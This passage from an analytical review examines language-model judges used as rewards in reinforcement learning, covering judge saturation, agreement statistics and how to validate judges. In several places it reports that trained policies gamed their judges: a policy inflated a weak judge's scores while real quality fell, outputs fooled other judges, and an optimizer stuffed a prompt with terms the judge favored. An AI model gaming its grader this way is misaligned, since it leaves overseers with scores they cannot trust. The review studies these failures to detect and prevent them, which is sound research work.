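The leniency c cancels, so a generous judge alone does not put PilotRL ahead. The credit h cancels only if both models have learned to exploit the judge equally. GPT-4o never trained on DeepSeek-V3's scores, so the comparison with it is more vulnerable to this bias than the comparison with plain reinforcement learning, which used the same task reward. The two unfamiliar benchmarks use new tasks but the same judge, so they do not solve this problem.

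Other experiments show how large h can become. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The score from that judge rose to 72% during training, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A constant bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite directions, so this is a sign of reward hacking, which the training judge's scores alone would not have revealed.

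A better training judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three stronger models to check the criteria that a training judge marked as newly satisfied by a medical policy. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. DeepSeek-V3 may be closer to GPT-OSS-120B, but no comparable test of PilotRL establishes this.

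The simulated environment is a separate source of error. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, prompted a language model to simulate ALFWorld. An agent succeeded on 97% of tasks in the simulation, but when the researchers replayed its actions in ALFWorld itself, only 3% succeeded. The same agent succeeded on 93% when it worked in ALFWorld from the start. In one case, the simulator accepted a command that ALFWorld does not support, and everything afterward was consistent with that mistake.

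PilotRL's simulator should do better because it can draw on a successful transcript, but that transcript covers only one route through the task. Simulation can also work well. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that with a simulator fine-tuned for ALFWorld, the success rate after replay was 96% of the rate in the real environment. Lu and colleagues report no such replay.

### Checks with other judges and with people

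Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen2.5-7B with two other models in place of DeepSeek-V3.

| Model in DeepSeek-V3's place | Plain reinforcement learning | PilotRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DeepSeek-V3) | 63.59 | 68.53 | 4.94 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 60.58 | 65.53 | 4.95 |
| GPT-4o | 64.65 | 69.55 | 4.90 |

PilotRL's lead barely changes when other models replace DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether they replaced it only for final grading or during training too. If they replaced it only for final grading, the result is evidence against a large advantage from exploiting DeepSeek-V3. Otherwise, each comparison still used the same model to judge training and to grade the results, so PilotRL could still have gained by exploiting its judge.

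With LLaMA3.1-70B as the judge instead of DeepSeek-V3, all 36 scores (six methods on six benchmarks) are lower by a surprisingly uniform 2.7 to 3.4 points. A stricter judge would lower every score, but the drop would normally vary more between a word game and a household task, or between a weak agent and a strong one, and retraining would add further variation. Without the individual grades, it is hard to know how much independent evidence this check provides.

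Even clear agreement between judges would not settle the matter. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a policy trained against one judge can learn to produce outputs that also deceive other judges.

Lu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3's judgments with those of human experts on 30 examples per benchmark for each of the three models. The experts agreed with 529 of the 540 judgments, or about 98%. This suggests that the judge is generally competent, but the results do not separate adherence scores from judgments of task success. The examples are also labeled with the names of the original models, so it is unclear whether they came from before or after training. This matters because only outputs from trained policies could reveal habits that a policy had learned because they raise the judge's scores.

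Agreement was lowest on TextCraft, at 84 out of 90. Lu and colleagues explain this by describing the task as creative writing and so partly a matter of taste. But in TextCraft, an agent must craft a specific item from given recipes, so success should be easy to verify.

Experts who read a transcript may also be unable to tell whether the simulator responded as the real environment would have. Replaying the agents' actions in the original ALFWorld, which has its own test for success, would check both the simulator and the grader without relying on another language model.

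## TraceLift: what happens when a judge gives every rollout the same score

A judge can push training in the wrong direction if it has a consistent bias, and it can also fail by giving nearly every rollout the same score, which is called saturation. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) worked out what saturation does to GRPO and recorded a training run in which it happened. Their method, TraceLift, avoids saturation by training a scoring model on pairs of good and slightly damaged reasoning.

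### A reward for reasoning that helps another model

TraceLift uses two models. A planner reads a problem and writes a reasoning trace that explains how to solve it. An executor reads both and writes code or a final answer, which a program then checks. Training updates only the planner and keeps the executor frozen, so any improvement has to come from better traces.

One coding task is to check whether a string consists of lowercase letters, an underscore and more lowercase letters. Without TraceLift, the planner's trace described a search pattern that could match part of a longer string, so invalid strings passed. After TraceLift training, the trace specified that the pattern must match the whole string.

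The planner's reward for a trace gives equal weight to two terms:

$$r = 0.5\,E + 0.5\,Q\,U$$

E is 1 if the executor succeeds with the trace and 0 if it fails. Q is the scoring model's rating of the trace, from 0 to 1. The last factor, U, is the uplift, which is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without it. In their main setup, Han and colleagues estimate each rate from three attempts.

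Because the rating multiplies the uplift, a well-written trace that makes no difference to the executor gets no reward for its quality. If a trace makes the executor do worse, a high rating increases the penalty. PPC instead adds its adherence score to the reward whether or not following the preplan helped.

### Why a constant score has no effect

Suppose that a judge replaces the scoring model and gives every trace in a group the same score, c. Let qᵢ be the executor's probability of success with trace i, and q₀ its probability without a trace. The expected reward is

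$$0.5\,q_i + 0.5\,c\,(q_i - q_0) = 0.5\,(1+c)\,q_i - 0.5\,c\,q_0$$

All traces in the group are for the same problem, so the last term is the same for each and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The factor 0.5(1 + c) multiplies both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. The resulting advantage is the same as a reward for execution alone would give. The value of c makes no difference, so a judge that gives every trace 0.3 is as uninformative as one that gives every trace 1.

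The derivation uses expected rewards. In practice, the uplift term includes extra runs of the executor, so the reward measures success with less noise than a single run does, even when the judge gives every rollout the same score.

The table shows two groups of four traces. The executor always fails without a trace, and with each trace it either always succeeds or always fails, so the uplift is 1 or 0. In the rows with noise, the judge gives the first trace a score of 0.9 for no good reason.

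| Group | Judge's scores | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traces work | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two traces work, with noise | 0.9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.95, 1, 0, 0 | +0.95, +1.05, −1.00, −1.00 |
| All four work | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All four work, with noise | 0.9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.95, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |

The noise hardly matters when some traces work and others fail, but when all four work, it determines the whole update because small differences are magnified, as in PPC. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar case in training recommendation systems, where one vote out of 40 can produce the same advantage as a unanimous choice.

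TraceLift has some protection against this. If the executor can solve the problem without a trace, the uplift is 0 for every successful trace, so the noise has no effect. If an adherence score were simply added to the reward, the noise would still affect it.

Normalizing each reward separately, as *GDPO* does, would not remove the noise either. A judge term that gives every rollout the same score would still contribute nothing, but a single stray score would get a full-sized advantage within that term, even in groups where some answers are wrong. Only the term's weight would then limit the stray score's influence.

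### Training a scorer on damaged reasoning

Han and colleagues built their training data from 3,000 programming problems and 3,000 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each problem came with a good reference trace, from which they removed final answers and finished code. They then instructed a language model to write damaged versions by introducing one type of error, changing as little as possible and not mentioning that anything was wrong. In mathematics, the model also had to update later calculations to match the error.

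Each subject has seven types of damage. In mathematics, they are arithmetic slips, wrong operations, dropped cases, confused units, unsupported jumps, stopping too early and padding with generic text. In programming, they include missing edge cases, off-by-one errors and algorithms that are too slow.

After filtering, the mathematics half contained 2,989 groups, each with one reference trace and, on average, 6.3 damaged ones. The padded traces averaged 235 words, compared with 50 for the references, so a scorer that favored length would rank the padded traces above the references.

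A language-model judge rated every trace on five criteria. Its prompt included the correct answer, which the scoring model does not receive. The damage appears to have been fairly subtle, since only 11.5% of all mathematics traces got low marks for understanding the problem, while 72.1% got low marks for correct calculation.

The scoring model learned to predict these ratings and to rank the reference above damaged traces for the same problem. The ranking part of its training loss is

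$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma(s^{+} - s^{-})$$

where s⁺ is the reference's score, s⁻ is a damaged trace's score, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. If both traces score 1, the loss is 0.69. If the reference scores 0.66 higher, the loss falls to 0.42. Training therefore penalizes saturation directly, whereas nothing in a judge's prompt does so.

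On 299 held-out mathematics groups, the scoring model ranked the reference above a damaged trace in 99.15% of pairs, with average scores of 0.933 for references and 0.273 for damaged traces. This is a strong result, but the errors in the training and test data were planted by the same procedure. A planner's own mistakes may look different, and the scorer could still miss them.

### The comparison with a prompted judge

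To test whether the trained scorer was necessary, Han and colleagues replaced it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with the same rubric. They used each version of the reward to train a Qwen2.5-7B planner on programming tasks. The last column combines all four benchmarks.

| Reward | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.90% | 60.37% | 58.00% | 29.50% | 50.49% |
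| Execution only | 70.12% | 61.59% | 59.00% | 32.75% | 52.28% |
| Prompted judge × uplift | 67.07% | 62.20% | 58.80% | 31.75% | 51.54% |
| Trained scorer, without uplift | 65.85% | 60.37% | 58.40% | 33.50% | 51.55% |
| Full TraceLift | 72.56% | 64.02% | 61.20% | 36.00% | 54.89% |

The judge gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 logged traces, or 95.5%. Training with a judge that always gives the same score should work about as well as training with the execution-only reward. Training with this judge did slightly worse, by nine of 1,228 benchmark problems, which could easily be chance. The lower scores on the other 27 traces might also have done some harm. If such scores were spread at random, about 17% of groups of four would contain at least one.

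TraceLift solved 41 more problems than the version with the prompted judge. Han and colleagues describe the TraceLift and execution-only results as averages over three training seeds. But each programming score corresponds to a whole number of problems, which is unlikely for so many averages, so the variation between runs is hard to judge. Estimating uplift from five attempts instead of three lowered the combined score to 53.18%. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over more attempts blurs useful differences between traces, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the drop.

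The advantage over execution-only training is more convincing because it appeared with all three planners and on every programming and mathematics benchmark. The combined gains ranged from 0.84 to 4.51 points. The only comparison with a prompted judge used a small model from the same family as the planner, so it is weak evidence about what a stronger judge would do.

The version without uplift is closest to PPC, because it adds the quality score directly to the reward. It used the trained scorer and still did no better than the saturated judge. A score that separates good traces from bad ones may be of little use if the reward doesn't also measure whether the trace helped.

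### Why an adherence judge might saturate

We can only infer that these results apply to plan adherence, because Wang and Zhang do not publish the distribution of their judge's scores. The small but widespread gains in PPC's ablation are weak evidence that its judge was not completely saturated.

Two statistics in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) can be used to measure saturation. The tie rate is the average share of rollout pairs within a group that get equal rewards, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every reward is equal. For an adherence judge, developers should calculate both from the adherence scores alone, because differences in correctness would hide adherence ties in the total reward.

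There are at least three reasons why an adherence judge might saturate.

**The plans may really follow their preplans.** This is plausible for PPC, whose policy starts from example plans written to follow a preplan. The judge would then be right to give nearly every plan a 5, and a more accurate judge would not help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores vary little across the outputs of the policy being trained.

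**The scale may be too coarse.** Plans that differ slightly can get the same score on a five-point scale. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, ties became less common in all eight settings. Policies trained on the ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate than the verdicts.

Asking for a score without an explanation, as PPC does, can also increase ties. In one of Zhang and colleagues' medical settings, removing the explanation raised the uniformity rate from 6.2% to 38.8%. The effect was much smaller or absent in most other settings.

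**The judge may be lenient.** It might overlook a missing step or accept a plan because it sounds sensible. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that two Qwen judges gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges gave the same solutions a wide range of scores. The quality of the solutions alone cannot explain that difference.

Stronger judges can also give many outputs the top score. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, asked Gemini-2.5-Pro to score machine translations. When it scored each translation separately, it gave the top score to 28–64% of them, depending on the dataset. When it scored the candidates for a sentence together, that range fell to 22–40%, and its average ranking accuracy rose from 56% to 70%. The model could therefore recognize differences between many of the tied translations when it compared them.

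### Telling the causes apart

Any of the three causes can produce many scores of 5, so the scores of the policy's own plans alone can't identify the cause. Developers also need scores for plans that they know do not follow the preplan. They could pair each plan with a preplan that recommends a different method for the same problem, since a preplan from another problem would be too easy to reject. They could then score all the pairs again on a finer scale, such as 0 to 100. The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause alone.

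| Cause | The policy's own plans | Mismatched plans | Own plans on a finer scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans really follow their preplans | Nearly all 5 | Mostly 1 or 2 | Still close together near the top |
| Scale is too coarse | Nearly all 4 or nearly all 5 | Mostly 1 or 2 | Spread out, in a repeatable order |
| Judge is lenient | Nearly all 5 | Many 4s and 5s | May stay high or spread out |

A wider spread on the finer scale is useful only if it reflects real differences. Scoring each plan several times would help check this. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* uses the spread of repeated scores for the same response to estimate a judge's error. If repeated scores for one plan vary as much as scores for different plans, the finer scale has only added noise. A judge could still rank plans consistently because of a bias, so people should also rate a sample of the plans.

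### Matched and mismatched plans as training data

Mismatched pairs could also train an adherence scorer, as damaged traces train TraceLift's scorer. Each pair should combine a good preplan with a good plan that does not follow it. Copying TraceLift's damage would teach the scorer the wrong distinction, because an arithmetic slip makes a plan worse without making it depart from its preplan.

For the equation 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, two preplans and two plans give four training examples:

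| | Plan factors | Plan uses the discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| **Preplan recommends factoring** | Match | Mismatch |
| **Preplan recommends the discriminant** | Mismatch | Match |

Each plan appears once in a match and once in a mismatch, and so does each preplan. A scorer that judged only the plan's quality would be right half the time, so to do better it has to compare the two texts. It could still rely on shared words, so the examples should also vary the wording independently of the method, as in the earlier four-plan test of a judge.

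The scorer would also need harder examples, such as a plan that follows its preplan until one step switches methods. Clear mismatches may be rare in a trained policy's output, and a scorer that learned only from them could give every other plan the same high score. Before training with the scorer, developers should therefore check both its accuracy on the constructed pairs and its tie rate on the policy's own plans.

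## How often adherence judges agree with human graders

A judge can spread out its scores and still give the high ones to the wrong plans. Researchers check for this by having people grade the same cases and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. Wang and Zhang report no such comparison for PPC's adherence judge, so the evidence must come from related judges. The closest one scores only plan adherence and belongs to Agent GPA (Goal-Plan-Action), a set of judges for AI agents.

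### Why raw agreement can mislead

If human graders accept nearly every case, a judge that accepts everything will agree with them almost all the time. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They used a language model's internal activations to produce short descriptions of the code it was about to write. A judge then decided whether each description matched the code the model wrote. This task is much like deciding whether a plan follows its preplan.

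Twelve people graded 130 of these descriptions between them, accepting 122 and rejecting 8. GPT-5 graded the same descriptions.

| | GPT-5 accepted | GPT-5 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 121 | 1 | 122 |
| People rejected | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 128 | 2 | 130 |

GPT-5 agreed with people on 122 of the 130 items, or 93.8%. But it caught only one of the eight bad descriptions, and a program that accepted everything would also have agreed on 122 items.

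Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, p_e, is how often the two raters would agree if each kept the same overall rate of acceptance but chose the items at random. For GPT-5,

$$p_e = \frac{122}{130}\cdot\frac{128}{130} + \frac{8}{130}\cdot\frac{2}{130} \approx 0.9250$$

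$$\kappa = \frac{0.9385 - 0.9250}{1 - 0.9250} \approx 0.18$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The program that accepts everything would score exactly 0.

The study's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5 was only a cross-check. Sonnet agreed with human graders on 125 items and rejected six of the eight bad descriptions, for a kappa of 0.69. It agreed with them on only three more items than GPT-5 did, but its false-positive rate (the share of bad descriptions it accepted) was 25%, compared with 88% for GPT-5. The false-positive rate matters more for an adherence reward, because each false positive rewards the policy for a plan that does not follow its preplan.

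The judge caught six of the eight bad cases, which is too small a sample to estimate its catch rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad plans. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good plans and rejects 80% of bad ones. If half the plans are bad, raw agreement is 87.5% and kappa is 0.75. If only 5% are bad, the same judge's raw agreement rises to about 94%, but its kappa falls to 0.55. This makes it hard to compare kappas from different sets of plans.

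### Agent GPA's judge for plan adherence

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, argue that one general-purpose judge has too much to look for in a long record of an agent's work. They split the job among specialized judges, each with its own prompt, including separate judges for plan quality and plan adherence.

Jia and colleagues tested six judges on 117 traces, which are logs of everything an agent wrote and did while answering research questions. The agent has a manager that writes a plan and delegates parts of it to a search agent. The search agent makes its own plan, takes up to four steps and then plans again. Experts had already marked 570 errors in these traces for an earlier benchmark, TRAIL. Jia and colleagues used 58 traces for development and kept 59 for testing.

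The adherence judge, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the whole trace. It is prompted to copy out the plan and list every deviation with its location in the log before giving a score from 0 to 3. To score a 3, the agent must complete every step, or explain any deviation and attribute it to outside events. In one example from the prompt, an agent planned to find a climate report with its search tool but instead tried to open a file at a made-up location.

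This differs from PPC in that the judge compares actions with a plan, rather than a plan with a preplan, and writes out its evidence before giving a score.

Three people also graded the traces. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human grades.

| Judge | Development traces | Test traces |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| **Plan adherence** | **0.82** | **0.77** |
| Execution efficiency | 0.73 | 0.76 |
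| Tool calling | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Logical consistency | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Plan quality | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The adherence judge is among the best of the six. Its kappa is slightly lower on the test traces, but with fewer than 60 traces in each half, a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Plan quality was much harder to judge on new traces, which makes sense because a skipped search is visible in the log, while the best plan for a question is partly a matter of opinion. A PPC judge may have a harder task than Agent GPA's adherence judge, since whether a plan uses a strategy is less concrete than whether an agent used a tool.

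The kappas in the table need some caution. The execution-efficiency judge matched human grades on only 35.6% of test traces, even with grades simplified to three levels, yet its kappa is 0.76. Ordinary kappa can never be higher than raw agreement, so the table may report weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, or kappas from a different version of the grades. The plan-adherence judge matched human grades on 86.4% of test traces with the simplified grades, which is consistent with its kappa, but that kappa could still include partial credit.

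It is also unclear how well the human graders agreed with one another. Jia and colleagues report human agreement of 0.70 on the development traces and 0.67 on the test traces, but they don't give a separate figure for adherence or clearly state which statistic they used. They describe one grader and one verifier in the main text, but three reviewers in the appendix. If the verifier could see the first person's grades, the two sets of grades were not independent.

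The adherence judge was fairly consistent with itself. Over five runs on each test trace, its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about a quarter of the distance between adjacent levels. That much noise is acceptable for an evaluation, but in training, GRPO could magnify it when all the rollouts in a group are otherwise equal.

### What the adherence judge caught and what it confused

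Jia and colleagues also measured how many of the marked errors each judge found. Annotators had assigned every error to one or more of the six judges. In the test traces, 65 of the 281 errors were failures of plan adherence. The adherence judge found 58 of them, a recall of 89.2%. Its recall on the development traces was 91.8%.

Its precision was much lower, at 52.3% on the test traces. In other words, only about half of the errors it flagged were adherence errors. The published figures imply the following counts:

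| | Judge flagged it | Judge did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence errors | 58 | 7 |
| Other marked errors | 53 | 163 |

Jia and colleagues attribute the low precision partly to the judges finding real errors that the original experts had missed. But the counts above include only errors that the experts had marked, and they reproduce the reported accuracy of 78.7%. The adherence judge's 53 extra flags therefore seem to be on known errors of another kind, such as badly formed tool calls.

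This matters for a reward because a judge that lowers an adherence score for unrelated mistakes is partly grading quality, which PPC's prompt tells its judge to ignore. The counts also leave out steps without any marked error, so they don't measure how often the judge criticizes an agent that is following its plan correctly.

Jia and colleagues provide the best evidence for an adherence judge, but they recommend it for debugging, where a person reviews each flag. For reward shaping they instead suggest the tool-calling judge, whose precision was about 88%.

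### Six judges against one

Together, the six judges found 267 of the 281 test errors (95.0%). TRAIL's single general judge found 154 (54.8%) with a description of how the agent worked and 151 without it, so the description explains little of the difference between the single judge and the six. The gap was wider for low-impact errors, of which the six judges found 80.7% and the single judge at most 29.8%.

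Specialized prompts probably help, but the comparison also gives the specialized judges six attempts at each trace and the general judge only one. Running the general judge six times and combining its findings would separate the effect of specialization from the effect of extra attempts. A fair comparison would also count false alarms, since a larger set of judges can find more errors just by flagging more.

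The result also depends on who decides whether a judge has found an error. Human checkers credited the tool-calling judge with finding 96.9% of the errors it was meant to find. When a language model checked the results from the same prompt, the figure was 78.6%. Jia and colleagues describe the language model as stricter.

Seven of the paper's eight authors list an affiliation with Snowflake, which sells a data agent, and they used the judges' findings to suggest improvements to that agent. They therefore have an interest in showing that the method works. They plan to release the re-annotated traces, which would let others repeat the comparison.

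The paper tests its judges on two other kinds of agent, but it does not test the adherence judge on them because neither produced visible plans. The adherence judge's results come from one agent system and one set of questions, and the test traces are new examples of the same kind of work.

### When agreement falls outside the tuning set

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that did well on the cases used to tune it and much worse on others. The judge rated the quality of software directories from 1 to 5. Its scores exactly matched the human scores for 80% of the 15 directories in the tuning set. With the same prompt, they matched only 51.9% of the reference scores on the full set of 54.

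These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54 directories. If the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. In that case, the full-set figure understates the drop because it includes the cases used for tuning.

However, senior engineers had scored only the 15 tuning directories. A language model scored the other 39, after being adjusted until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Some of the judge's apparent errors on those 39 could therefore be errors in the reference scores, as Wahi acknowledges. The result is evidence of overfitting, but it does not cleanly measure how much agreement with people the judge lost.

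Four rounds of rewriting the rubric with tighter definitions and special rules did not help, and exact agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. It rose to 51.9%, a gain of five directories, when Wahi kept the rubric's wording and made the judge give its reasons before its score instead of afterward. Repeated runs of Wahi's test suites usually differed by at most one case, so the gain is probably more than random variation, though it comes from one judge and one task.

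PPC's judge gives only a score. Asking it to write a short comparison of the preplan and plan before scoring would be an easy change to test.

### Recognizing a strategy

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could recognize a reasoning strategy, which is closer to plan adherence than code quality is. The researchers altered a model's internal activations to make it use a particular strategy, such as backtracking or planning its next steps. Judges then decided whether the altered reasoning used the strategy more clearly than the original did.

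Three people checked 200 of these comparisons, 40 for each of five strategies. The judges matched the human verdict 82% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest, at 75%, for "procedural planning", which means defining a subtask or outlining what to do next. The highest was 85%, a difference of only four comparisons.

These figures are raw agreement, which, unlike kappa, is not corrected for chance. In the main experiments, the judges rated steering toward procedural planning as successful in 86–95% of cases. If people accepted a similar share of the 40 comparisons, a judge that always output "yes" would have agreed with them more often than the real judges did. Fang and colleagues do not report how many comparisons people rejected, so the 75% agreement does not show whether the judges could tell successful steering from unsuccessful steering.

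The task also differs from checking adherence. The prompt suggests counting how often a strategy appears before and after the change, whereas a plan-adherence judge has to decide whether a plan uses the particular strategy in its preplan. A single switch of method can matter more to that decision than the number of steps that look like planning.

### Detailed rubrics and better agreement

The most favorable evidence comes from *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 320 office, finance, travel and other everyday tasks. Its grader, Claude Opus 4.8, scores each turn of an agent's work for goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and verification of results. On 50 turns from 25 tasks, the grader's agreement with the average scores of three experts had a kappa of 0.851, close to the 0.874 the paper reports for agreement among human experts.

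This shows that a language model can grade how a task was done, not just its result, about as consistently as people can. None of the four scores measures plan adherence, but "goal alignment" is related. Averaging three people's scores removes some individual error, so close agreement is easier to reach with the average than with one person's scores.

The rubrics probably improve agreement because a grader can look for specific actions instead of forming a general impression. Each task has its own rubric, with an average of 39 descriptions of specific behavior. In a task that compares sales records from three sources, for example, a top score for verification requires checking that the matched and unmatched records add up to the total. A turn that runs the code without inspecting the output gets a middle score.

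An adherence judge could use the same idea. If a preplan recommends factoring 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, the rubric could score a plan high if it writes the left side as a product and treats each factor separately, and low if it solves for x with the discriminant. Writing the rubric before the judge sees the plan would keep the plan's wording from influencing the rubric. This would take more computation because each PPC rollout has its own preplan and would need its own rubric.

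Wu, Zhu and colleagues also used their grader to choose training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on 5,000 successful agent trajectories, chosen either at random or for high process scores. The high-scoring trajectories produced better results at every size. The average task score rose from 0.326 to 0.410 for the smallest model and from 0.551 to 0.637 for the largest. Task scores measure what the agent achieved, so the gain isn't just higher marks from the process grader.

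However, using a grader once to choose data is safer than using it as a reward. The trajectories already existed, so the models that wrote them could not adapt to the grader the way a policy in reinforcement learning can.

### What a validation should report

A validation of an adherence judge should give separate results for plans that people accept and plans that people reject, with the number of each. A judge that accepts everything can still have a high overall agreement rate, and kappa alone does not show whether a judge more often accepts bad plans or rejects good ones. If a judge catches 90% of bad plans, researchers need about 35 bad plans to estimate that rate to within 10 points. People rejected about 6% of the plans in Sen Sharma and colleagues' sample, and at that rate researchers would have to grade around 570 plans to find 35 bad ones.

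They can reduce this work by sampling according to the judge's scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge gives a 5 to 95% of a policy's plans. Researchers have people grade 150 of these plans and 50 of the plans with lower scores. People reject 15 of the first group (10%) and 40 of the second (80%). After weighting each group by its real share, bad plans make up

$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.135$$

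of the total. The judge caught only 0.04/0.135, or about 30% of them. Raw agreement would still be 89.5%, because most plans are good. Researchers can also plant errors in good plans to get more bad cases, but planted errors may be easier to spot than a policy's own.

At least two people should grade every plan independently, because their agreement shows how clear the question is. If they often disagree about whether a plan follows its preplan, a judge that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong. For PPC's top score, people would have to guess how a different preplan would have changed the plan, just as the judge does. Even perfect agreement with them would therefore validate only the judge's assessment of whether a plan follows its preplan, and not its assessment of whether the plan depends on it.

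The test should include tasks that were not used to write the prompt, choose its examples or select the judge. Besides new problems of the same type, a judge tuned on algebra should be tested on geometry or probability, where plans use different methods and vocabulary. Where a plan names specific actions, a program may be able to check some of them by rule, which gives a reference that does not depend on people or language models.

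Finally, the sample should include rollouts from the trained policy, taken at several points in training. Wahi describes an optimizer that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's scores for the agent's explanations. The optimizer added a standard introduction full of the judge's preferred terms, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Human grades of the agent's earlier outputs could not have revealed this. An adherence judge that agrees with people at the start of training may also stop agreeing with them by the end.

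## C2-Faith: judges tested on planted errors and deleted steps

Researchers can also test a judge without human grades by deliberately damaging good text, so that they know what is wrong and where. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) did this with worked mathematics solutions. They tested whether judges can detect missing steps and steps that do not follow from earlier ones.

### Planting the damage

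The solutions come from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions in which people rated each step. Mittal and Arike kept 450 solutions in which the raters had marked every step as correct and useful, with a median length of 13 steps.

For the error test, a language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution. The model was prompted to write a step that could appear plausible on its own but did not follow from the earlier steps, for example by reversing an inequality or applying the wrong rule. One edit changed "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Another changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but breaks the argument.

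For the completeness test, a program removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps at random. The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all released in 2025.

### Detection and false alarms

In the simplest task, the judge reads a solution up to a certain step and decides whether that step follows. Each judge did this once with the damaged step and once with the original. The run with the original matters because a judge that rejected every step would catch every damaged one.

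Mittal and Arike use "false positive" for a good step that a judge flags. The term is used above for a bad case that a judge accepts, so the table lists flagged good steps as false alarms.

| Judge | Bad steps flagged | Good steps flagged (false alarms) | Difference in points | Chance of at least one false alarm in eight good steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 | 94% |
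| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 | 62% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 catches the most bad steps, but o4-mini is much better at telling bad steps from good ones. The last column, calculated by assuming independent errors, shows why false alarms matter for a reward. If an adherence judge had o4-mini's false-alarm rate, it would wrongly mark down at least one plan in 58% of groups of eight good plans. GRPO can magnify such an error, as in the PPC example.

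Combining judges does not solve this. Mittal and Arike suggest that several judges together could catch more than 98% of the bad steps. But a panel that flags a step whenever any member does would also flag at least 29.6% of good steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone flags that many.

Some of the false alarms may come from the test's design. The published prompt has a slot for the earlier steps but apparently none for the problem, and it requires that all the information needed to derive a step be present. A good step that uses a number from the problem would fail this requirement. PPC's adherence judge receives the problem, so it should make fewer such errors.

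### Finding the bad step in a full solution

In a harder task, the judge reads the whole solution and names the first step that does not follow, or reports that there is none.

| Judge | Damaged solutions flagged | Exact step named | Intact solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

A random guess among 13 steps would be right about 8% of the time, so the judges can locate many errors. But GPT-4.1 also flagged more than half of the solutions in which people had approved every step. If half of all solutions were damaged, only 62% of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct.

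The judges also tended to name a step before the planted error, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges settle on the first suspicious step instead of reading on. The many false alarms fit this explanation, because a judge that can name only one step misses the planted error if it flags an earlier one. Asking for every suspicious step, as Agent GPA's prompt does, would avoid this problem.

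### Which errors o4-mini missed

Mittal and Arike sorted the edits by how similar the damaged step was to the original, from 0 (no matching characters) to 1 (identical).

| Edit | Similarity to the original | Cases | Caught by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number changed | Above 0.9 | 130 | 93.1% |
| Operator changed | Above 0.9 | 117 | 94.9% |
| Minor rewrite | 0.8–0.9 | 161 | 91.3% |
| Moderate rewrite | 0.5–0.8 | 37 | 81.1% |
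| Major rewrite | Below 0.5 | 5 | 100% |

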